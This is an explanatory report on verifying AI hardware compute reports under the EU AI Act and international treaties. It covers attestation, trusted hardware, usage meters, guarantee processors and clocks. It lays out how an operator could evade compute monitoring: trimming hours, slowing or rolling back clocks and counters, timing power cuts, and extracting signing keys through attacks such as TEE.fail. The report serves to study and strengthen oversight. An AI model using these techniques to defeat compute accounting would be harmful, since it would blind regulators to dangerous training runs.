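# Verifying compute usage reports from AI hardware that the reporter controls

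## What a compute usage report claims and who controls the evidence

A compute usage report is a statement by the operator of AI hardware about which chips ran, when and for how long, how much they computed, and on what task. Governments have begun to ask for these reports because the compute that went into a model roughly indicates what the model can do, and because a developer can estimate it before training ends. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers find gains outside the main training run. They still rate compute as the best proxy available before deployment, partly because outsiders could in principle check it.

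That check is hard because the party making the report usually owns most of what could confirm it: the chips, the clocks that timestamped the records and the disks that hold the logs. This party, the *prover*, may be a developer, a cloud company or a state. The *verifier* is the regulator, auditor or treaty partner that has to decide whether to believe the report. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying compute workloads as a problem that still lacks a technical solution.

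### From chip-hours to operations

Regulators count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Operators more naturally count in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip available or running for one hour. Converting between these units requires the chip's peak arithmetic rate and the *utilisation*, which is the share of that peak that a workload achieves. Utilisation stays well below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

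The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the calculation in its standard form:

compute = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during a run, the provider applies the formula to each stretch separately and adds up the results.

Take 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a peak of about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. ("Dense" means that the figure leaves out a shortcut for skipping zeros.) The operator runs them for 30 days at 40% utilisation:

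10,000 × 2,592,000 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 7.2 million chip-hours and just over 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law. If the operator cuts the reported time by 5%, to 28.5 days, the same formula gives about 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A cut of about 2.5%, or 18 hours out of the 30 days, would be enough.

The figure can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. For a large dense language model (one that uses all its parameters on every input), training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the figure for the example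 cluster.

Erben and colleagues say that one possible way to verify a declared amount is to check whether the two methods agree. This should work well against honest mistakes, since a faulty clock doesn't affect a token count. It seems much weaker against deliberate understatement, because both numbers come from the operator's own records, and an operator that takes 5% off the hours can also take 5% off the tokens.

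### Four ways in which a report can be false

The reported duration, 18 hours in the example, may be wrong because the run started earlier or ended later than the record shows, or because the clock that produced the timestamps ran slow.

A report can give the wrong amount of compute when the hours are right but another factor in the formula is wrong. Reporting 39% utilisation instead of 40% brings the example run to just under 10^25, and so does leaving 250 of the 10,000 chips out of the count. An error in the peak rate is less obvious. The European Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and H100-class chips do 8-bit arithmetic at about twice their 16-bit rate. An operator that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit peak would report about half the true figure, even if the chips, hours and utilisation were all correct.

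Utilisation is probably the least certain of the four factors, because it is an average over a whole run and a wide range of values looks plausible. In a worked example for a model trained on H100s, the Commission assumed 50%. At 50%, the 10,000-chip run would come to 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter more than at 40%.

In a wrong description, the report includes all the chip-hours but misstates what they were for. This can change the declared total because the guidelines count only some work. They exclude model evaluations, tests in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses, exploratory research that yields only lessons for the researchers, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score outputs during training. They count the generation of synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible, and this includes discarded samples. A developer that generates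 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to include the compute for all 100. If the example operator labels two of its 30 days of training as evaluation, the declared training compute falls to about 0.96 × 10^25 operations, even though the report includes every chip-hour.

Even an honest operator with a perfect meter on every chip would face a version of this problem. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, and the guidelines exclude the repeated calculations from the count. The number of operations a chip performed therefore differs from the number its owner has to report, and somebody has to supply the correction.

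A report can omit a run, or a whole cluster, even if every line in it is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that one easy way to do this is to rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide verification into checking whether declared uses of compute were as claimed and checking whether undeclared uses exist, either inside known data centres or in hidden ones.

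Separating omitted runs from misreported ones makes sense, because a run reported with a false duration, amount or description still leaves a record that a verifier can test. When a run is omitted, there is no record to test, so the verifier has to subtract the declared use from the hardware's total capacity, which always leaves some remainder.

### What the operator controls

Most of the numbers in a report pass through equipment that the operator administers. The table sets out what that control allows.

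| Under the operator's control | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Host software (operating system, drivers, job scheduler) | Decide which jobs appear in the record, under what name, and with what start and end |
| Firmware settings | Change clock speeds, power limits and monitoring features |
| Performance counters | Withhold, reset or alter readings, since host software collects them |
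| System clock | Shift or slow every timestamp that depends on it |
| Log storage | Delete or rewrite entries afterwards |
| Network | Choose which chips work together, and delay, drop or replay messages to a verifier |
| Power supply and meters | Alter energy readings, or put other equipment on the same line |

The operator's control over the evidence has limits. A chip maker can place a secret key in each chip and keep the keys used to certify it at its own premises, where the operator has no access. The verifier can time events on its own clock. There are also physical limits: a message cannot travel faster than light, and a memory chip cannot hold more than its capacity. Even at full utilisation, 10,000 H100-class chips cannot perform more than about 2.6 × 10^25 16-bit operations in 30 days, and they would need at least 11.7 days to perform 10^25. These bounds hold whatever the logs contain,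 but they are loose on their own. The 30-day ceiling for the example cluster is two and a half times its actual use.

Verification schemes use cryptographic tools to tie an operator's records to something outside its control. A *nonce* is a fresh random number that the prover could not have known before the verifier released it, so the prover cannot have prepared in advance an answer that depends on it. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

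A *commitment* is a hash that the prover gives the verifier to fix data that it will reveal later. The verifier learns nothing about the data from the hash, but can use it to confirm that the data has not changed once the prover reveals it. An entry in a usage log may have only a few plausible values, so the prover needs to mix a secret random string into each entry before hashing it. Otherwise the verifier could hash every plausible start time and see which one matches.

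A *digital signature* is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It links the message to the key but doesn't show that the message is true. This also limits what a verifier can conclude from reports that the chips themselves sign. For example, an operator with a slow clock can hash, commit to and sign a 28.5-day record of a 30-day run, and both the hash and the signature will be valid.

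### What the law requires

The clearest reporting duty is in the European Union's AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the legal text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider's extra duties include evaluating the model, mitigating risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft.

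The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's guidelines say providers should estimate their compute before a large training run starts, since they have to plan and allocate the hardware in advance. A notification may therefore be a forecast filed before any logs exist. It must give the amount in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how it was estimated. At that precision, the example run rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which does not show whether it was above or below the threshold.

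A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold sends no notification, although the guidelines tell it to keep monitoring its actual use. So an operator that understates its compute to escape the extra duties will most likely keep a low figure in its own documents rather than file a false notification. The regulator can ask for those documents. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires a provider's technical documentation to include the computational resources used for training, the training time, and known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. For all other providers, a regulator can compare the three figures with one another, even if they all come from the same source.

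The guidelines let providers use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate just under 10^25 is therefore compatible with a true value of up to 1.3 × 10^25. On the example cluster, these values correspond to runs of 29 and 38 days. The 5% cut that takes the example below the threshold is a sixth of the permitted margin.

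This does not make the cut legal, because a provider who knows the true figure and reports a lower one is not using its best judgement. The Commission says it allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training is complete. But a regulator who discovered a 5% gap would need evidence beyond its size to show that it was more than a poor estimate. A technical check accurate to within 10% would be more precise than the current European rule, though it still could not settle a case as close to the threshold as the example.

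The law provides for checking the figures mostly through powers to demand information and access. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*, reported for the news site The Next Web that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Article 92*, the legal text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient.

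Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of its evaluators' activity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

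These are strong powers, but they apply to the model. The regulation's rules on evaluations contain no procedure for testing a compute figure, and the guidelines prescribe how to calculate one but not how to verify it. An evaluator with access to the weights could count the parameters, which would establish one factor in the architecture-based formula. The number of training tokens would still come from the provider's records, as would the hours and the utilisation. The study by Erben and colleagues discusses whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large clusters as ways to verify training compute, but it is outside advice and does not represent the Commission's position.

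Summaries of the American counterparts, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, usually give a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and describe duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The example run would be at about a tenth of that threshold, so no plausible clock error would put it over.

### A domestic regulator and a rival state

How much this evidence is worth depends on who is asking for it. A domestic regulator has legal authority over the operator, so it can request documents, send experts and fine a company that refuses. Under the European Commission's regulation, the Commission may also reopen proceedings that it closed based on incorrect or misleading information. Employees may disclose violations too. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but note that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices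 a violation needs and how loyal they are.

A domestic regulator may also find a second set of records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer gives notice of a large training run and the cloud company renting out the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. A false notice would then require the two companies to collude, but a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud company to confirm its notice.

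Finally, a domestic regulator can usually assume that the chip maker is not part of any deception. A signature from a key that the maker put into the hardware is then evidence that the operator does not control, unless the operator has extracted the key.

A rival state checking compliance with a treaty can assume much less, because it can't raid offices or fine companies, and the prover may be a government that can silence witnesses, take chips apart and put pressure on manufacturers. Baker and colleagues therefore hold that verification should work even against states determined to conceal violations. They think security features built into AI chips could offer the most insight into how the chips are used, but they call untrusted suppliers a severe problem and think insecure chips may need replacing. If the verifier's country makes the chips, the prover also has reason to fear that they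 contain a hidden channel for espionage or sabotage.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly says that rivals would need hardware that detects tampering, joint audits to rule out backdoors, and supply chains secure enough that nobody can alter a chip before it is installed. It reports no consensus on whether hardware-based verification between states is feasible. Expert views range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

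In this setting the verifier can still rely on its own clock, physical limits, and devices that both sides have inspected. It cannot impose fines, but Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming the worst of a state that refuses. The precision required also changes, because their paper is about the use of thousands of chips over several months, and at that scale a missing 18 hours matters far less than a missing data centre.

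## Attestation and trusted hardware

The operator of a data centre administers almost everything in it, but not the keys that chip makers place in the hardware. *Attestation* uses such a key to sign a statement about a device's identity and software. In remote attestation, the verifier is elsewhere and exchanges messages with the device over a network that the operator may control.

Attestation is a standard feature of *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), parts of a processor designed to run code that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. For example, a hospital could analyse patient records on a rented server without showing them to the cloud company.

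A cloud customer uses trusted hardware for protection from the cloud operator, and chooses the code that runs on it. A regulator using the same technology to verify compute reports has to allow for the possibility that the customer is falsifying the record, or that the customer and the operator are the same company.

### How a chip proves what it is

Nvidia introduced the first commercial TEE for AI chips with the generation that includes the H100. It has published little about the internals, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and compared it with the company's patents. Their account, together with the nonce that attestation protocols generally use, gives this sequence:

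1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each chip gets a different key and a certificate that identifies it as a genuine Nvidia product.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the one after. The chip also hashes the firmware, which engineers call *measuring* it, and mixes the result with the fused secret to derive an attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key.
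3. The verifier sends a nonce. The chip has to include it in the statement it signs, so the operator cannot reuse a statement from last month.
4. The chip signs a report with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of permitted values.

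Nvidia's own verification software checks the certificates before it requests the report, but the order makes no difference to the result.

### What a valid report leaves open

If every check succeeds and nobody has copied the key, the verifier knows that one specific chip was running specific firmware at some moment between the nonce and the reply.

A verifier can already use these reports to count chips. Ten thousand valid reports with 10,000 different keys show that the operator has access to 10,000 genuine chips, and the operator can't inflate the count by having one chip report twice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a registry of the chips' public keys that a verifier could compare with ownership records. The verifier could then at least identify which of the operator's registered chips were missing from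 the reports.

The report doesn't show how much the chip computed. An idle chip and a fully loaded one can return the same 64 hashes, so all 10,000 chips in the previous section's example could return valid reports after performing anywhere from zero to the physical maximum of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The reports also contain no information about chips the verifier did not challenge.

Attestation also leaves the time between reports unchecked. According to Gu and colleagues, an H100 enters or leaves its protected mode at a reset. If the verifier challenges each chip daily at noon, an operator could reset the chips at 12:01, run any workload in ordinary mode, and reset them into protected mode the next morning. Challenging every chip once a minute would make this impractical, but 10,000 chips would then generate 432 million reports over 30 days, and those reports would still not measure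 how much work the chips did.

A GPU's attestation report covers the firmware that runs the chip, not the training program. A separate report from the neighbouring CPU covers the virtual machine (a software-defined computer inside the real one) that sends work to the GPU. However, a virtual machine can start from approved code and then load something else from a disk. The attestation can be connected to a declared task only if the approved code records everything it loads later.

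### What current data-centre GPUs offer

Nvidia's system, GPU Confidential Computing, needs a CPU with its own TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU protects the virtual machine, the GPU protects its own memory, and the two encrypt what they send each other. In the current generation, the GPU releases the keys for this traffic only after the attestation checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

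Gu and colleagues tested how well the H100 is isolated from the rest of the machine. They read the 16-megabyte window through which a host computer normally inspects and controls the GPU. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields in this window returned values. In protected mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes, and 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, still returned values. Nobody outside Nvidia knows what all of those 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain them.

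Gu and colleagues also found a weakness that matters more for usage records. The CPU and GPU encrypt the content of their commands but leave much of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable and changeable. A hostile host could use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which they say may partially undermine the integrity of the computation. A log of commands sent might then differ from the commands carried out, though the weakness would not let the host forge an attestation report.

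Their experiments covered a single GPU, and frontier training uses thousands. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines a newer Blackwell server in which one customer can have a protected group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The example cluster would need 1,250 groups of eight. The customer can verify that the GPUs are in protected mode and that the links between them appear healthy, but cannot yet obtain attestation evidence about the software that manages those links or the routing tables that determine which GPUs can reach each other. An operator's claim that two groups of chips worked on separate jobs would therefore rest partly on software that the verifier has no signed evidence about.

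*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern the use of trained models, reports that Google and Amazon sell TEE infrastructure but do not offer protected execution through Vertex AI and Bedrock, their main services for running AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the H100's TEE system the most relevant for governance because the TEE is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that TEE-based workload attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before regulators could depend on it.

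Even so, some use is possible now. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on signed records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, together with a temporary key that signs all code and data loaded afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can then check them against the signatures. This makes a declared run harder to falsify, but the developer can still do an undeclared run on the same chips with different software.

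Monitoring software from chip vendors is easier to install but weaker as evidence. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an opt-in service that lets data-centre operators track the utilisation, power use and errors of their GPUs. Operators install the software on their own machines, so they can leave some machines out. American legislation has so far concentrated on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled chips, which would help a regulator find the chips but would not show how much they computed.

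### What a usage meter would add

A meter would turn two snapshots into a total. Suppose each chip keeps a lifetime count of its operations that nobody can reset, and signs the current value together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier reads every chip before and after the reporting period and adds up the differences:

total operations = sum over all chips of (final reading − initial reading)

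The work between the readings is now in the sum whatever the chip was doing and whatever the operator's logs contain. For the example cluster, this would take 20,000 readings instead of 432 million, and the verifier could time them by its own clock. (A signed timestamp from the chip would need trusted time inside the TEE, which is a separate problem.)

AI chips already have performance counters that record operations and memory accesses so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset these counters. A secure meter would count similar quantities, but under rules that the user cannot change.

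The meaning of the total depends on what the counter measures. A counter of clock cycles records how long the chip was active and gives the same reading at 40% utilisation as at 80%. A counter of arithmetic operations comes closer to measuring FLOP, if it counts operations in every numerical format. But it would include the repeated calculations that the European guidelines exclude, so its total would be an upper bound on the reportable figure.

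O'Gara and colleagues propose a *monotonic counter*, a component whose value can rise but never fall. Keeping the count through a power cut is hard because flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. One compromise is to save the count every hour and use a capacitor, a small store of charge, to save the latest value when the power fails.

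Without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each save and lose the record of almost an hour's work each time. Eighteen such cuts would hide the 18 hours needed to bring the example run below the European threshold. They also suggest rounding the counter up whenever the chip restarts. If it rounds up by a full hour's work, power cuts can only make the total too high. With ten restarts per chip during the run, the excess could reach 100,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the example's 7.2 million. That error seems tolerable to me in general, but not for a run within 2.5% of a threshold.

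O'Gara and colleagues consider a small, separate cryptographic module easier to secure than a full TEE, and suggest that such a module and secure meters might be enough for compute accounting. A designer would still have to protect the meters, the signing key and the connection between the meters and the module, because the module will sign a false count if it receives one.

### Receipts from a guarantee processor

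A total per chip doesn't show which model the work went into. A developer with a large legitimate business serving customers could plausibly claim that most of its operations were *inference*, the running of models after training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware intended to show which model the work went into as well. The design, called flexHEG, puts the AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a *guarantee processor*. This processor monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and can sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" without disclosing the exact amount or the model's design.

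Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for calculating the total. The guarantee processor on each chip keeps a list with a count for every chip whose work could have influenced that chip's data. When a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches the list. The receiving chip's guarantee processor adds any new entries to its own list and keeps the higher count where both lists contain the same chip.

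The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept only a running sum, B would have 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

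An operator could try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose hashing all data that enters the cluster from outside. The guarantee processor accepts the data only if an auditor has inspected it or its hash has been public for long enough. In their example, the hardware stops every run at 10^26 FLOP and waits three months before accepting the output of an earlier run. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in successive runs would then take at least 30 months.

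Such a delay would also slow ordinary research, since developers often start from a saved model. Petrie and Aarne note in a footnote that the procedure may miss work towards results that a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts at synthetic reasoning data. The European guidelines explicitly count discarded samples, so the signed total could be lower than the legal one.

This approach assumes that the guarantee processor knows how many operations its AI chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from performance counters, an analysis of the code sent to the chip, or power measurements. If the count comes from the AI chip's own counters, the guarantee processor protects a number that it did not produce. Their more ambitious design puts the guarantee processor on the chip's data path, where it could recompute a small random share of the results. They suggest giving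 it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip for this.

### Whether the owner can extract the key

An operator that copies the signing key can sign any compute total, and all five certificates will still be valid. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that CPUs protect signing keys poorly, but it is less clear for GPUs.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from the traffic. The attack worked against both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and quoted the researchers as saying that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could also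 use the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing and run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its server processors as the platforms concerned and keeps the company's earlier "out of scope" position.

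This position is defensible for the product the companies sell. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that TEE designers gave up resistance to physical attacks for very low overhead, and that customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. For compute reports, the same position is nearly disqualifying on its own, because the party under suspicion has physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues had already warned that current TEEs are not built to withstand an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects.

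*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM, to the way current processors encrypt memory, and argues that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. It proposes supplementing the chip maker's signature with an organisation's endorsement of the machine. This could work where an independent cloud company hosts a developer's chips, but not where the developer would be endorsing itself.

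Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021, that extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An operator may be able to repeat a software attack across thousands of machines, whereas TEE.fail requires installing a device in each server in turn.

These results don't show that an owner can copy an AI chip's key or alter its meter. TEE.fail extracted keys from CPUs, whose memory sits in removable modules. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues say that probing it is technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip, but also that Nvidia doesn't claim its design protects against such attacks. I expect extracting a GPU key to cost considerably more than extracting a CPU key, but a state would have a much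 larger budget than a university laboratory.

The number of chips an operator would have to compromise depends on how much of the run it wants to hide. In the example, leaving out the work of 250 of the 10,000 chips, or about 32 eight-chip servers, is enough to bring the reported total below the European threshold. Hiding half of the run would require falsifying 5,000 meters, which is much more work and gives an inspector many more chances to notice.

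Petrie and Aarne therefore argue that a *tamper-evident* enclosure, one that shows signs of interference, is sufficient for verification. If a share *p* of the chips has been altered and an inspector examines *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 250 of 10,000 chips have been altered, inspecting 120 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the inspector recognises only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance falls to 78%. Both figures hold only if the operator can't restore the enclosures before the inspector arrives. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable.

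A stricter option is a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which deletes the key or disables the chip when it detects an intrusion. IBM and Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices of this type with the highest American security rating, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so an enclosure for them must release the heat while keeping tools out. False alarms would also be expensive. If each enclosure had one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose about two chips a week, along with the keys needed to sign their final readings.

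### The dispute over new silicon

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues advocate flexHEG because they think rival states lack alternatives. In their view, major powers are unlikely to restrict AI without credible assurances about their competitors. Open inspection could provide these assurances, but it would reveal military and commercial secrets, and the advocates doubt that the powers could agree on an inspectorate they all trusted. A flexHEG device could instead check the work locally and release only a yes or no. The advocates are confident that some version is technically feasible, though early ones might compromise on security.

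One objection to trusted hardware is that a state cannot prove to a rival that a chip contains no hidden logic. The chip's owner might fear a secret surveillance channel or a command that switches the chip off. The verifier worries that a chip made in the prover's country contains a way to falsify the meter. O'Gara and colleagues observe that hidden circuits become harder to find as chips become more complex. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed in the 1990s to let the government listen in. It never became widely used, partly because of privacy concerns.

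Petrie and Aarne propose several safeguards for the guarantee processor. It would be small and its design public, so that each side could scan random samples and compare them with the design. Its makers could use reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure may be easier to check. Or each enclosure could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would decide by majority vote. They also propose that the processor accept new firmware only when several parties have signed it, because whoever controls a meter's firmware can control its readings. At present, Nvidia alone can approve firmware for its security processors.

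I find these answers fairly convincing for the guarantee processor but much less convincing for the AI chip beside it. Scanning a sample shows that the sampled chips match the design, and a vote protects against one dishonest manufacturer but not two that collude. The AI chip, however, has tens of billions of transistors and a secret design. A guarantee processor on its data path can limit what the chip sends out and recheck some of its results, but it can't easily detect computation that leaves no trace in the output. Recorders outside the chips avoid the need for a mutually trusted chip, and timed computing tasks avoid the need for a chip that holds a secret key.

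### Lead times

Petrie and Aarne compare four places where a developer or manufacturer could add these features:

| Change | Time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New circuits on the chip or its board | 3.7 to 7.9 years until chips with them displace older ones in frontier development | Needs the chip maker, and cannot reach existing chips |
| Parts added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years for a basic tamper-evident enclosure | Easier for the owner to separate from the chip |
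| New firmware | Faster than new hardware | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and relies on the chip's existing physical security |
| Software in a TEE | Near term | The owner can simply run other software |

The range for new circuits is the sum of two estimates. Once the manufacturer begins active work, it might take one to four years to add the changes to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier work. A project that began in October 2026 would finish between the middle of 2030 and the autumn of 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, but by their own figures, new circuits can no longer meet that date.

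They think TEE-backed software may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They see it as a stopgap for verification between states, to be combined with tamper evidence, other sensors and intelligence work. O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that can reach existing chips because manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without meters, and each year of delay adds to the stock that a later meter would not cover.

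## Clocks that the reporting party controls

Secure meters would take years to reach most AI chips, and even a perfect meter would count a chip's operations without recording when they happened. The hours in a compute usage report come from clocks, and the operator controls most of those too. In the 10,000-chip example, a clock has to lose only 18 of the run's 720 hours to bring the reported compute below the European threshold.

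### Four things that people call a clock

*Wall time* is the date and time of day, which a computer usually gets from a time server. A *cycle count* is the number of ticks an oscillator has made since some starting point, often when the machine powered on. A *monotonic counter* goes up by one when software sends it a command, and an *operation counter* goes up when the chip does arithmetic.

*T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023) distinguishes a time point, the moment at which something happened, from a duration, the time between two events. Wall time gives time points, and a cycle count gives durations if the reader knows how fast it ticks. The other two counters don't measure time. An operation counter, for example, shows the same number before and after an idle week.

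| Clock or counter | What it can support in a report | If the operator slows or pauses it | If the operator resets or replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall time | The dates on which a run started and ended | The run looks shorter | The run can appear on other dates |
| Cycle count | The length of a run | The run looks shorter in the same proportion | The time before the reset disappears |
| Monotonic counter | The order of records, and whether any are missing | New records get no new numbers | An old log can pass for the current one |
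| Operation counter | The amount of computing | The total is too low | All work before the reset disappears |

The monotonic counter is meant to stop *rollback*, in which the operator restores an old copy of a program's saved state. Suppose the operator copies the disk of its logging software on day 10, trains for 36 hours, and then restores the copy. The software continues from day 10 with a valid signing key and no trace of the 36 hours. If each record includes the value of a hardware counter, the restored log might end at 5,000 while the counter is at 5,900, and the difference exposes the rollback. This works only if the operator can't restore the counter along with the disk.

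### Why a TEE has no trustworthy time of its own

Software on a server usually measures time with the *timestamp counter*, a cycle count built into every processor of the Intel and AMD family. On recent Intel processors it ticks at a fixed rate, however fast the cores are running. But the operating system can overwrite it, and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can change what each virtual machine sees:

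reading = multiplier × true ticks + offset

With a multiplier of 0.95, a 30-day run lasts 28.5 days by the machine's own clock. Using the offset to subtract 36 hours once has the same effect. Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, points out that a malicious hypervisor can also stop an ordinary virtual machine's counter from advancing.

A TEE protects code and data from the machine's owner, but the owner's software still decides when that code runs. The problem is easiest to see in Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE that protects part of a program, called an *enclave*, instead of a whole virtual machine. In the newer version of SGX, an enclave can read the timestamp counter directly. The operating system can't change the value while the enclave is running, but it can interrupt the enclave, change the counter, and let the enclave continue. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer,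 2023) explains that the enclave can detect an interruption but can't check how long it lasted.

Anwar and Srivastava, in *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time*, describe three ways to attack a clock even when the timer itself is secure. The operating system can keep the timekeeping code waiting or delay the message that carries the time to the program, and an attacker on the network can delay or corrupt messages from time servers. Encryption doesn't prevent delay, because an attacker can delay a message without reading or altering it.

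The second attack was demonstrated on a timer that Intel once provided for SGX. The operating system delayed each encrypted time message by a random period of up to one second, which caused errors of several seconds when the enclave measured durations of a few seconds. Intel removed this timer from its Linux software in 2020.

*Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (2019) proposed a way to repair Intel's timer, which ticks once per second. TimeSeal adds its own counting threads to measure time between ticks, and uses several of them so that the operating system can't easily tell which one to interrupt. The prototype had a resolution below a millisecond and limited the error under attack to milliseconds. However, TimeSeal depends on the Intel timer, which is no longer available.

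### A security chip as the timekeeper

Many servers contain a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a small security processor that holds keys and can sign statements. The Trusted Computing Group specifies it in the *TPM 2.0 Library* standard, whose latest version dates from March 2026. A TPM also has a clock with one-millisecond resolution and can sign the clock's reading together with a verifier's nonce.

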